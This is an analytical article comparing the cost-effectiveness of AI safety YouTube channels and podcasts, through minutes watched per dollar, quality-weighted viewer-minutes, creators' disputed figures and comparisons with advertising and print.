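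When 80,000 Hours started its video program, its explicit aims included prompting career changes, making AI risk a more respected subject and motivating people to act. In March 2026 it was still reporting the program's results as views. For its job board, it reported about 181 new placements, based on a survey of 91 hiring organisations. A job board sends applicants straight to an employer, so its role in a placement is much easier to trace than that of a video someone watched years before. 80,000 Hours could still ask the people it places whether they had seen AI in Context and when.

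It has used this kind of information once, when it cut its spending on ads and YouTube sponsorships. No other funder or creator has publicly reported changing its spending as much based on what viewers did afterward.

Mox's fellowship pitch cited both viewing time and career changes but gave no evidence linking them. Mox planned for 20 creators to spend three months making videos. It argued that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes, and said, without giving a source, that Miles "has inspired dozens of career changes". Dozens is plausible, since Miles has made videos for a decade and Abramovitch heard of three cases after asking only about 50 people. But a donor can't check the number, or tell whether "inspired" means that Miles caused the changes or merely encouraged them.

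Other programs have mostly described their output and reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Frame Fellowship set its creators a quota of videos on AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute gave the number of projects it had funded, and Trazzi's Manifund updates gave follower and view counts. ControlAI is an exception because it also counts messages to lawmakers. Funders may ask for more in private, but none of these public reports compares viewers' beliefs before and after watching.

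Cost is a good reason not to demand a controlled experiment from every grantee. The cheaper of the two video trials described earlier would cost about $38,000, nearly two-thirds of Miles's 2020 grant. Several funders could split the cost of one trial that tests a few typical videos. Asking people how they entered the field is much cheaper, because courses and fellowships can add the question to their existing application forms.

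### Finding rare career changes

A survey of viewers could easily miss a video's most valuable effect. Suppose a video reaches two million people, and 20 of them, or one in 100,000, become AI safety researchers because of it. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen viewers would have about a 90% chance of including none of the 20. Researchers would need to survey about 300,000 viewers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

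Those 20 people could still outweigh everything else the video did. If a donor would pay $100,000 for each additional researcher, the 20 recruits are worth $2 million, or $1 per viewer. A second video that reached 20 million people but recruited nobody would have to do 10 cents' worth of good per viewer to match the first. A survey might show that the second video changed more minds, but it would not reveal the first video's advantage.

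Starting with the people who changed careers is much easier. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in the field in 2026. If all 20 recruits were among them, they would make up about 1% of the fellows, and a survey of every fellow could find them.

Fellowships would learn more by asking everyone who applies, because many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The form could ask where people first heard about AI alignment, then show them a list of channels and ask which they had watched before deciding to apply. The list would help people remember videos they had forgotten, while the open question would pick up influences missing from the list. Applicants would also answer before spending months among people who all know Miles's name.

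The fellowships could then compare the applicants they accepted with those they rejected. If 10% of all applicants but 20% of successful ones had started with Miles's videos, that would be some evidence that they attract unusually promising people. If the shares were 10% and 5%, his channel might be good at making people want to work in AI safety but less good at reaching the people fellowships want to train.

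## Cost per minute watched, channel by channel

Donors can't wait years to see whether a channel produces researchers, so Abramovitch and Chen used minutes of viewing as their measure. In September 2025 they estimated how many minutes people had watched each channel per dollar it had cost. They then weighted the minutes by quality, but the unweighted figures depend less on opinion, and creators could check them against their own records.

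In his introduction to the newsletter version, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved. He was also considering a fellowship for creators, so he had some interest in videos appearing cost-effective.

### The calculation

The formula is

minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched) ÷ (spending + unpaid time − revenue)

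Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He used creators' own watch-time data when they sent it, and otherwise assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video on average. He counted equipment, editing and salaries as costs, plus the market value of any unpaid work, because the creators could have earned money doing something else. He subtracted what the channel had made from advertising and sponsors.

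Counting unpaid time matters most for cheap projects. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views, or about 4.6 million minutes if the average view covered a third of the film. One commenter, William Kiely, divided that by the $20,000 prize the film had won and got 228 minutes per dollar, though he wasn't sure the prize had covered Shepherd's costs and time. If she had spent $15,000 and given up $50,000 of other work (both invented figures), the result would be 70 minutes per dollar.

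### The ten channels

The minutes per dollar in this table come mostly from two lists that another commenter, Michael Dickens, calculated from Abramovitch and Chen's spreadsheet. One list gives each channel's views per dollar, and the other a score that averages views per dollar with minutes per dollar. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the minutes, and Robert Miles's known figure of 31.6 sets the scale. Because Dickens rounded his numbers, most of the results could be off by about 10%. The TikTok figure is the one Trazzi quoted when he disputed it. A dash means the article doesn't explain the input.

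| Channel | Cost | Watch time | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000, reported | Reported | 340 |
| Species | $200,000, reported | Reported | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 less $500,000 revenue, partly estimated | Reported | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000, estimated | Estimated | 160 |
| AI Risk Network | – | – | 130 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | – | – | 55 |
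| Robert Miles | $1,000,000, estimated | Estimated | 32 |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132, reported | Estimated | 28 |
| Doom Debates | – | – | 18 |
| The Inside View (TikTok) | $24,000, estimated | Estimated | 18 |

One independent check on the scale is Dickens's estimate that AI in Context got 36 views per dollar. Its average view lasted about 9.4 minutes, which gives about 338 minutes per dollar.

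The top three channels sent Abramovitch their watch time, while he estimated it for Miles and Rational Animations. Errors in those estimates could explain some of the gap, but not much of it. Miles's actual watch time was about one and a half times the estimate, while the gap between him and AI in Context is more than tenfold.

AI in Context was the best value, even though it spent over $100,000 on one video. Chen estimated that other creators spent $10,000 to $20,000, and said he might have expected many cheap videos to be the best value. Spartz's costs were $100,000 for all the videos on his channel and another $100,000 for a year of his time.

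Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because, according to Abramovitch, it had spent more than all the others combined. He first estimated the total at about $3.5 million by adding $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund (a grantmaker that closed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed), and 10% for donors he might have missed. That estimate would have given the studio roughly 35 minutes per dollar, slightly ahead of Miles. The studio then told him that the real total was $4,395,132, which lowered its score by a fifth.

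That total may still be higher than the cost of the existing videos. It is a sum of grants, and one of Open Philanthropy's covered two years from 2024, so some of the money may have been for videos that didn't exist yet. On the other hand, the viewing time includes all the studio's videos, even its very popular film about the Game of Life, which isn't about AI.

Averaging the ten scores gives about 135 minutes per dollar, but that average gives a $24,000 TikTok account the same weight as a $4.4 million studio. The seven channels with a published cost had spent about $6.5 million in total for about 400 million minutes watched, or about 62 minutes per dollar. That is about half the 120 minutes per dollar in Mox's fellowship pitch.

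### When a channel earns money

Subtracting revenue is reasonable if the question is how much donors have to contribute. But it makes scores very unstable for channels whose revenue nearly covers their costs.

Nathan Labenz told Abramovitch that Cognitive Revolution had cost roughly $500,000 over a couple of years, half for production and half for his salary. Abramovitch thought this undervalued Labenz's time, so he valued it at $250,000 a year for two years, which raised the total to $750,000. He then subtracted $500,000 of revenue, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If he had accepted Labenz's figure, the net cost would have been zero and the formula would have divided by zero. Abramovitch acknowledged that the show "somewhat breaks my formulas".

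If the figure of 230 minutes per dollar is based on the net cost of $250,000, people had watched about 58 million minutes. Dividing those minutes by the full cost of $750,000 gives 77 per dollar, and the show drops from third to fifth. If the show earned another $200,000 from sponsors without gaining any viewers, its minutes per dollar of net cost would rise to more than 1,100.

A score like that could easily mislead donors. Sponsors already pay for most of the show, so a donation might only replace money that Labenz would have raised anyway, even though the show may be an excellent use of resources. Reporting minutes per dollar spent alongside minutes per dollar donated would avoid the confusion.

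### Three figures for Robert Miles

Miles's score can be 32, 155 or 479 minutes per dollar, depending on what goes into the calculation.

Abramovitch found a public record of about $300,000 in grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to Miles over three years. Miles had been making videos for about ten years, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Using a script, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing on Miles's own channel, or about 32 minutes per dollar.

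Miles objected to both numbers. He had paid for his early videos himself and thought he had first asked for funding in 2018, when he got about $40,000 for a year. He used Deep Research, an AI research tool, to add up his grants, and the total also came to about $300,000. The tool may have used the same public record as Abramovitch, so the match is weak confirmation. At that cost, the 46.4 million minutes YouTube recorded for his channel come to 155 minutes per dollar, or 479 with his estimate for Computerphile added.

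| Minutes counted | Cost counted | Minutes per dollar | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million, own channel, estimated | $1 million, grants and unpaid time | 32 | Computerphile, and a third of the channel's real watch time |
| 46.4 million, own channel, reported | $1 million | 46 | Computerphile |
| 46.4 million | $300,000, grants only | 155 | Computerphile and Miles's unpaid time |
| 121.2 million, both channels without his earliest videos | $300,000 | 404 | Unpaid time, Computerphile's costs and the earliest videos |
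| 143.7 million, both channels | $300,000 | 479 | Unpaid time and Computerphile's costs |
| 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | Computerphile's costs |

Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up while he funded himself. Abramovitch and Chen applied the same rule to everyone else, so the fairest figure for Miles's own channel is probably 46, which would leave him in seventh place.

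The 479 figure instead measures total viewing per dollar of grants. Even for that purpose, 404 is better, because no grant could have paid for the videos Miles made before he had any funding. Both figures leave out the cost of Computerphile's filming and editing. Miles's donors didn't have to pay it, but a new creator without a popular channel to appear on would.

Another commenter pointed out an error in the other direction, since Miles had used some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money to start and support other projects. The grants for his videos alone therefore came to less than $300,000, though nobody has published how the money was divided.

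### Corrections to the TikTok account and the podcast

Trazzi's TikTok account tied for last place at 18 minutes per dollar. He objected that the watch time figure was too low by a factor of ten, and that he had worked only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week. Using the resulting cost of $8,000, he initially calculated 389 minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch refused to change the cost, and thought it should be $26,000 instead of $24,000. Trazzi had posted his first clip on 15 June, 13 weeks before the comparison, and most of his work in that time was unpaid. Abramovitch argued that if evaluators ignored unpaid work, creators could improve their scores for a while just by not paying themselves. He said he had treated Species and Doom Debates the same way, and that it had hurt them more.

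Trazzi accepted the $26,000 figure for the sake of argument. Dividing his own count of 4.15 million minutes by that figure gives 160 minutes per dollar, which would move the account from last place to about fourth.

The original error probably came from the average clip length Abramovitch used. He had only a view count, so he multiplied it by an average clip length and the share of a clip watched. His figures of 217 views and 18 minutes per dollar count each view as about five seconds, or a third of a 15-second clip. But most of the account's viewing came from clips of over a minute, and the real average was about 50 seconds per view. An average clip length that isn't weighted by views can be badly wrong for any channel with a few long hits.

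The two men disagreed about whose fault this was. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes and received views. Trazzi said the request had come on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer, and that nobody had told him watch time was the key figure. Chen apologised for leaving out Trazzi's feedback. He said that he and Abramovitch had about a quarter of a full-time job between them for the project, and that they preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public. He hoped eventually to have a database that anyone could edit.

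A more basic problem with the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast is that Abramovitch divided the viewing of the institute's whole channel by the cost of the podcast alone, which Trazzi guessed was $500,000 ($100,000 a year for five years). The podcast had only about 1 million of the channel's 17 million views, and the channel's biggest hits were probably expensive to make.

Abramovitch replied that he had meant to measure the whole channel, that the institute hadn't answered his request for data, and that the result had a wide margin of error. But if he was measuring the whole channel, he needed the whole channel's costs. For the podcast alone, if the average episode lasts two hours and viewers watch 33% of it on average, a million views would be 40 million minutes, or 79 minutes per dollar. At 12%, the average for Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, they would be 14.4 million minutes,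 or 29 per dollar. Both figures are far below the 160 in the table.

### What 80,000 Hours paid per hour

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published its own figures for AI in Context. It put the cost of the first video at $0.11 per hour watched and the second at $0.39, including staff time.

The first figure matches the team's totals, since about $160,000 divided by 1.4 million hours is $0.11. The second doesn't quite match, since about $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. A total cost of $163,000 would give the reported $0.39, so the team may have valued staff time differently in the two calculations. Uncertainty about how long people watched the second video affects the estimate more. If the average view covered 35% of it, the cost was about $0.28 per hour.

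The first video got 525 minutes of watch time per dollar and the second got 144. The two cost nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from total watch time. The second had higher direct costs, $64,000 against $50,000, mainly because crews, studios and travel for a shoot in the San Francisco Bay Area were expensive. 80,000 Hours assumed, without checking, that the second video took the same 450 hours of staff time as the first.

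The first video's cost had also risen since September, from $126,000 to $160,000. Direct spending was almost the same, and the difference is in the price of staff time. If both totals cover the same 450 hours, Abramovitch's figure implies $167 an hour and the later one $244.

Neither total includes the cost of building the team. According to 80,000 Hours, Messinger started as head of video in February 2025 and the channel launched on 9 July. She alone must have worked more than 800 hours by then. Leaving out that work makes sense when estimating what another video would cost, but a donor starting a similar channel from scratch would have to pay for it.

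Even so, the videos were cheap by the organisation's standards. In a comment on *[Linkpost] 80,000 Hours review* (2025), Vasco Grilo divided 80,000 Hours' total costs by the time people spent on its content and got $14.90 per hour for 2022 and $18.00 for 2024. The 2024 figure is more than 40 times the second video's cost per hour. However, Grilo's total also covers career advice, a job board and headhunting, which don't mainly produce content. A fairer comparison would use the costs of the podcast and website alone, but the review doesn't give them.

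### What else a dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen compared the channels with simpler ways of buying attention. They estimated that promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or roughly 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans, which works out to 7.5 minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

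The YouTube estimate seems about right. In the prebunking experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the cost was roughly 5 cents for each person who watched at least 30 seconds, which is 10 minutes watched per dollar or slightly more.

Even the lowest channel in the table got about twice as many minutes per dollar as advertising, and AI in Context got about 40 times as many. The true gap is wider, because the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement. The channels' advantage comes from YouTube showing their videos for free. A new channel can't count on that, but anyone with $8,000 can buy about 64,000 minutes of advertising.

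Sponsoring an established creator falls somewhere in between. One commenter, Camille, suggested comparing the channels with this approach. Spartz estimates that sponsoring a video with a million views costs $30,000 to $70,000. If the sponsor gets one minute and every viewer watches all of it, that is roughly 14 to 33 minutes per dollar. Paying for a whole episode, as ControlAI did with SciShow, could buy many more, but the price of that deal isn't public.

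Otto Barten calculated that the Existential Risk Observatory's newspaper and magazine articles yielded 254 minutes of reading per dollar, assuming people spent 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. This would put print close to the best YouTube channels. But the result depends on his readership estimates, which come mostly from circulation figures and may be too high. If only a fifth of a newspaper's readers looked at the article, the result would be about 50 minutes per dollar.

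Advertising can also distort the channels' own scores. Suppose a podcast buys every view of a one-hour episode at 3 cents each, and people leave after 15 seconds. The true result is about 8 minutes per dollar, but a script that assumes people watch 33% of the episode would count 20 minutes per view and report about 660 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch counts the advertising as a cost, but this doesn't correct the inflated minutes. Correcting them requires real watch time, which Labenz supplied for his own channel.

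### What the next dollar would buy

All the figures in the table are averages over past spending, but a donor wants to know what more money would achieve. Abramovitch wrote that "we probably want to be doing this at the margin" but thought averages were still a useful benchmark.

AI in Context is the only channel with published costs for successive videos. Its first two videos together got 327 minutes per dollar, but the second alone got 144. The score of 340 would have misled a donor deciding in September 2025 whether to pay for the second video, though 144 is still far better than advertising. By March 2026 the second video had over 3 million views, which would raise its figure to about 160 if the average view stayed the same length.

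More money also doesn't necessarily mean more videos. Scriptwriting was the main bottleneck for the 80,000 Hours channel. It doubled its video staff from two to four, adding people in production and editing, but the third video still came out five months after the second. The team said it had avoided the holidays and attempted something more ambitious. It hasn't published what that video cost.

Liron Shapira argued that the method is unfair to young channels like Doom Debates, and compared it to judging the chip company Nvidia by its first year. A new channel pays for equipment, training and mistakes at the start, and Abramovitch and Chen's ranking compares its first-year results with another channel's results over ten years. He has a point, but AI in Context ranked first after two months. Abramovitch agreed that donors should also look at growth, and favoured starting with small grants and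 expanding the ones that worked. A fair test would compare channels at the same age, for example by minutes per dollar in their first two years.

Channels that failed are missing. One commenter noted that this matters for judging whether to fund AI safety videos in general, but not for choosing between existing channels. Suppose a donor gives ten new creators $100,000 each, and two get 300 minutes per dollar while the other eight get 5. The average is 64, but a survey a year later would probably include only the two successes, giving an average of 300. Mox wanted "emerging" creators for its fellowship, so its donors needed an estimate that included people who never found an audience.

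A video's minutes watched per dollar can keep rising for years, because people can go on watching it after the donor has paid for it. Using Abramovitch's cost figure of $126,000, AI in Context's first video went from about 340 minutes per dollar in early September 2025 to 667 in December. Rational Animations had a little over 20 million views when Dickens did his calculation, and 34.2 million by August 2026. Some of the new views went to videos it had made since then, and nobody has published what those cost, so its current score could be higher or lower than 28.

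A video that came out last week will look expensive next to one from 2018, even if it ends up costing less per minute. Comparing videos on their first year of watch time, which YouTube's dashboard already records for creators, would remove most of this bias.

Abramovitch planned to update the spreadsheet as creators sent data, and then to cover podcasts, books, articles and eventually research and lobbying. No 2026 edition appears to exist, so the only public ranking still describes the channels as of September 2025, before AI in Context's second video and before the Frame Fellowship's first creators started work.

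## How much a minute of viewing is worth

A minute of video may matter more if a senator watches it than if someone leaves it playing in the background. To allow for such differences, Abramovitch and Chen multiplied viewer-minutes by three weights and called the result the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM). They hoped it could do for AI safety what units of healthy life do for global health charities.

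### The three weights

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience, on a scale where a person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Abramovitch expected most audiences to fall between 1 and 10 but allowed for extremes, from 0 for someone who watches alone on their deathbed to perhaps a billion for an audience of only the US president. He gave every channel at least 2, because people who watch YouTube have internet access and free time.

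Qf, the fidelity of the message, measures how well a video gets its point across and how important that point is. The average Robert Miles video has a fidelity of 1. If a donor would trade ten minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video's fidelity is 0.1. Normal values run from 0.01 to 10, though no channel besides Miles's got more than 0.5.

Qm is how far the donor agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Suppose a donor most wants viewers to move into AI safety careers and values a call to pause AI half as much. A video calling for a pause gets 0.5, and one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible gets −1.

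The last two weights overlap. Fidelity already includes the importance of the message, so a donor who cares a lot about one message could easily count that preference twice. The audience weight is an average, so a few people can dominate it. One viewer worth a million, among a million viewers worth 1 each, doubles the average. Chen argued for including Dwarkesh Patel because he has such viewers. Heads of state and of very large companies have said they are fans.

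Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. They compared this with 10 for paying people the average world wage to watch, and 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement, whose mostly American audience they gave a weight of 3.

The range is hard to reproduce. Trazzi's complaints about the ranking imply total weights of 12 for Miles and 2.4 for Cognitive Revolution. Multiplying these by the channels' minutes per dollar gives about 380 and 550 QAVM per dollar, both well above 300. The range fits the unweighted minutes better, so Abramovitch and Chen may have confused weighted and unweighted minutes, or changed some weights after writing the range.

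The scores also depend on the reference points. Chen suspected that comparing viewers with a random human inflates the scores, and suggested a random American instead. Abramovitch put the average American at about 7, based on income, so this change would reduce scores of 150 to 300 to about 21 to 43. A reader of Abramovitch and Chen's newsletter version wanted to replace Miles with the AI company Anthropic's own videos, since Miles is among the best and Anthropic's videos show what the public would get without donors. Either change would multiply every score by the same factor, so the order of the channels would stay the same.

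### One channel under two sets of weights

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve per dollar. Michael Dickens replied that anyone making them would have to invent some of the inputs, that readers would disagree about those inputs, and that changing them would radically change the results. Abramovitch and Chen published their ranking a week later, and the entry for Trazzi's own YouTube channel, The Inside View, supported Dickens's point.

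Abramovitch gave the channel a total weight of 0.2. Trazzi calculated 2.7, from an audience weight of 6, a fidelity of 0.45 and full agreement with the message. The channel got about 55 minutes per dollar, so the two totals give very different scores:

| | Weight | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch | 0.2 | 11 |
| Trazzi | 2.7 | 150 |

With a score of 11, the channel was probably ninth of ten, above only Trazzi's TikTok account, and barely better than paying strangers to watch. With a score of 150, it would easily pass Rational Animations, which had an audience weight of 4 and a fidelity of at most 0.5, and so can't have scored more than about 56. Any weight above about 1 would have been enough for the channel to pass it.

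Trazzi had good reasons to object. His second most watched video was an interview with Miles, whose own videos had 60 times the weight of Trazzi's. Labenz had agreed to show one of Trazzi's interviews on Cognitive Revolution, where a minute of it would have counted 12 times as much. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable and guessed that many of Trazzi's viewers were already interested in AI safety. But that could also be a reason for a lower weight, if such viewers have less to learn.

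Trazzi's 2.7 isn't neutral either, because he gave himself the maximum weight for agreement on the grounds that his videos express his own values, which is true of almost any creator. But halving that weight would still leave the channel at about 75.

Errors in the data and disagreement about the weights together produce very different estimates for the TikTok account. Abramovitch's figure of 18 minutes per dollar, with a weight of 0.1, gives about 2 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi's corrected figure of 160 minutes per dollar, with a weight of 1, gives 160. Trazzi first claimed a weight of 2, but halved it after Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve a fidelity of 0.9.

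A donor who distrusts these weights can work out how large a weight would have to be to change a decision. AI in Context got 340 minutes of viewing per dollar, and Miles's own channel got about 46, based on his real watch time. Miles is therefore the better choice only for a donor who thinks a minute spent watching his channel is worth more than about seven minutes spent watching AI in Context. Abramovitch's poll and the Computerphile audience are some evidence for a large ratio. Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought that rating one channel's views at over ten times another's was "a pretty big call".

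### The first minute and the hundredth

QAVM counts every minute equally, so one person watching for 100 minutes counts as much as 100 people watching for one. Dickens thought this was wrong because a viewer's first minute on a subject probably matters far more than the hundredth. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, pointed out that creators usually say the most important things first. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would produce more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million).

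Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but was fairly sure he would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He asked Dickens when he had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less, and compared such videos with a ten-minute video, a 100-minute podcast and a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read. He concluded that value grows slightly more slowly than minutes, but that treating them as proportional was close enough.

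Their answers can be written as a formula in which a view lasting m minutes is worth m to the power a. If a = 1, all minutes are worth the same, and a lower a means that later minutes are worth less. Someone indifferent between 5 million hour-long views and 100 million two-minute views has an a of about 0.88. Dickens suggested a logarithm, which makes the value of each extra minute fall much faster. With the logarithm of (1 + m), it would take about 27 million hour-long views to match the 100 million two-minute views.

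The table shows how AI in Context's first video and Trazzi's TikTok account score under these rules. The video got 36 views per dollar, averaging 9.4 minutes each, and the TikTok account got about 200 views per dollar, averaging 0.8 minutes each. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Value of a view | AI in Context | The Inside View (TikTok) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to minutes | 340 | 160 |
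| Minutes to the power 0.88 | 260 | 165 |
| Logarithm of (1 + minutes) | 84 | 118 |
| The same for every view | 36 | 200 |

The order changes when a is about 0.7. In Kaufman's terms, a donor who would swap the 100 million short views for fewer than about 9 million hour-long ones should prefer AI in Context, and a donor who would require more should prefer the TikTok account. This is only a rough guide because it uses average viewing times. As Dickens recognised, a proper calculation would use each person's viewing time. It should also add up each person's viewing across a channel's videos, but Chen noted that creators don't have that data.

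Abramovitch's argument about books supports a stronger conclusion than the one he drew. If people act only after many hours of engagement, then a person's later minutes are worth more than their first, and counting all minutes equally undervalues long podcasts. Matt Brooks, another commenter, doubted that people act on any single video, even a good 30-minute one. He would prefer 20 million 25-second views of The Inside View to 500,000 30-minute views of Cognitive Revolution. The Cognitive Revolution views would total almost twice the viewing time, but he thought many of those viewers were already taking action or watching for entertainment.

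Both sides may be right about different goals. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most at the Harvard talk, as Dickens would expect, but career changes seem to follow years of reading and watching, which fits Abramovitch's view. A donor should therefore discount later minutes heavily if the goal is to introduce people to the subject, but not if it is to gain researchers.

Creators can't always choose a video's length freely, either. Messinger doubted that a five-minute video would do well on YouTube. She also said that the effort of making a video isn't proportional to its length, so skipping one 45-minute video wouldn't save enough effort to make nine five-minute ones.

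### Ranking the channels by views

Dickens recalculated the ranking using views per dollar. He also tried the geometric mean of each channel's relative scores for views and minutes (the square root of their product), so that a channel needs a decent score on both to rank highly.

| Channel | Rank by minutes | Rank by views | Views per dollar | Rank by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 1 | 2 | 36 | 1 |
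| Species | 2 | 3= | 35 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 3 | 5 | 23 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 4 | 3= | 35 | 3 |
| AI Risk Network | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 6 | 7= | 7 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7= | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | 8 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 9= | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The Inside View (TikTok) | 9= | 1 | 217 | 5 |

When the channels are ranked by views instead of minutes, only the TikTok account moves far. It rises from a tie for last to first, with six times as many views per dollar as any other channel. Cognitive Revolution drops two places because its average view is long, and every other channel moves by one place at most.

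Correcting the data changes the ranking more than switching formulas does. With the corrected figures, the TikTok account rises from fifth to first by geometric mean, well ahead of AI in Context. The Future of Life Institute's podcast falls from third to eighth or ninth if it gets credit only for its own views instead of the whole channel's.

### Actions, neglect and originality

Trazzi wanted to replace minutes with actions. His formula keeps the three quality weights and adds two more:

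quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × actions per view × neglect × originality

The neglect factor is higher for a kind of video that the field lacks. Trazzi compared the field to a gold rush, in which some people find new ideas and others spread the news through podcasts, dramatised scenarios or technical explainers. He thought it made more sense to compare channels of the same kind, and then ask which kind was scarcest.

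The originality factor is higher for videos with new ideas than for those that repeat popular ones. His example was *Writing Doom*, which Suzy Shepherd made from her own screenplay. He thought that if someone watched it and five videos about *AI 2027*, Shepherd's film would change them more than the average one of the five.

That is plausible, and it is another argument about diminishing returns, since the fifth video on one scenario probably adds less than the first. But Trazzi gave neither factor a scale, so two people could use his formula and disagree even more than he and Abramovitch did. If original videos lead to more actions, the formula also counts their originality twice. Neglect is useful for deciding what to fund next, but is a poor measure of how well a past video did.

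Data is a bigger obstacle. Without public counts of actions, nobody can rank the ten channels this way.

### An hour of video and an hour of reading

80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours without the video, which makes reaching them more valuable.

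The first video cost $0.11 per hour watched, or between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one hour of reading. The second cost $0.39 per hour watched, or between $1.17 and $117 for the same equivalent. The estimate behind these ranges is uncertain by a factor of 100, while the best and worst channels in the ranking differ by a factor of about 19 in minutes per dollar.

80,000 Hours wrote that even at 1/300, the cost would be towards the low end for programs it considers worthwhile. It didn't publish those programs' costs, and the nearest public figure is Vasco Grilo's $18 per hour for the whole organisation in 2024. By that standard, the first video is good value if an hour of viewing is worth at least 1/160 of an average hour of engagement with 80,000 Hours, and the second if it is worth at least 1/46. Both thresholds fall inside the estimated range, so the claim is plausible but far from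 certain.

Wittenberg and colleagues found video slightly more persuasive than the same words in text, so most of the discount must come from who watches and how closely. A survey of who watches AI in Context would therefore narrow the range more than another comparison of video with text.

### The cost of a changed mind

Otto Barten counts changed minds, which are closer to what a campaign wants than minutes of viewing. He gave no cost for the Existential Risk Observatory's 1.8 million changed minds, but his other figures imply one.

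He calculated that a dollar buys 254 minutes of reading. If people spend 57 to 123 seconds on an article, that is about 120 to 270 readers. At his lasting conversion rate of 22%, a dollar changes 27 to 59 minds, or 2 to 4 cents per changed mind.

By comparison, AI in Context's first video cost about 1.8 cents per view. To match Barten's figure, it would have had to change the minds of at least half its viewers. No test of any material on AI risk suggests that this is possible, so either newspaper articles are far more cost-effective than the video or Barten's estimate is too generous.

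The estimate is probably too generous, because it relies mostly on circulation. The Existential Risk Observatory used a similar method for its first year, 2021, when it placed articles in two Dutch newspapers, De Telegraaf and Het Parool. It counted the papers' entire claimed readership of about 1.2 million, including 540,000 in print, as the articles' audience, and cited research finding that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an article. At that rate, the articles would have changed the opinions of 180,000 to 240,000 people. But many people who buy a newspaper skip any given article, and visitors to its website may never see the headline.

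If only a fifth of the assumed readers read the articles, the 1.8 million conversions fall to 360,000. If half of those came from guessing or from people trying to please the researchers, 180,000 remain, at 17 to 37 cents each. A video costing 1.8 cents per view would then have to persuade 5% to 11% of its viewers to match the articles' cost per conversion. Both discounts are guesses, but they show that either articles or video could be cheaper per conversion.

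### Bed nets and malaria

A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post, lilly, made a more basic objection to QAVM. A year of healthy life is valuable in itself, but a minute of viewing is valuable only if it leads to something else. Counting viewer-minutes is therefore like counting bed nets distributed instead of malaria cases prevented.

Health charities count the bed nets they distribute, and can justify this because trials have measured how much malaria the nets prevent. Counting viewer-minutes would be equally useful if researchers knew how many minutes it takes to change a viewer's mind or prompt an email, and if that number were similar across videos.

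Neither condition holds. No trial has measured the effect of a minute of an alignment video, and the apparent gap in emails between Siliconversations and Rational Animations suggests that the effect varies widely between videos. The weights are supposed to capture such differences, but Abramovitch chose them after watching the videos and talking to people, without measuring what viewers did.

The objection is weaker when the videos are alike. Two explainers with similar lengths, topics and audiences probably have similar effects per minute, so the one with more viewing minutes per dollar is probably the better buy. The objection is much stronger when comparing a TikTok clip with a two-hour podcast, which lilly suspected work in quite different ways.

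Fundraisers can easily lose sight of the difference between viewing time and attention. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "two hours of attention per dollar", but a video can play without anyone paying attention to it.

### Which conclusions hold under every unit

| Conclusion | Minutes | Views | Weighted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context is better value than Rational Animations | Yes | Yes | Yes, for almost any plausible weights |
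| Short clips are better value than AI in Context | No | Yes | Only if later minutes count for much less |
| Robert Miles is better value than AI in Context | No | No | Only if his minutes are worth over seven times as much |
| The channels are better value than YouTube advertising | All ten | Four of ten | Most of them |

At 3 cents a view, a dollar of YouTube advertising buys 33 views, nearly as many as AI in Context's 36 and far more than Miles's 7. A Super Bowl advertisement reaches 15 viewers per dollar, which is better than half of the channels. The case for funding a channel instead of buying advertisements therefore depends on longer viewing being worth more, which Dickens and Abramovitch disagree about. Longer viewing seems likely to be worth more here, because a 15- or 30-second advertisement can hardly explain why AI might escape human control, and its viewers didn't choose to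 watch it.

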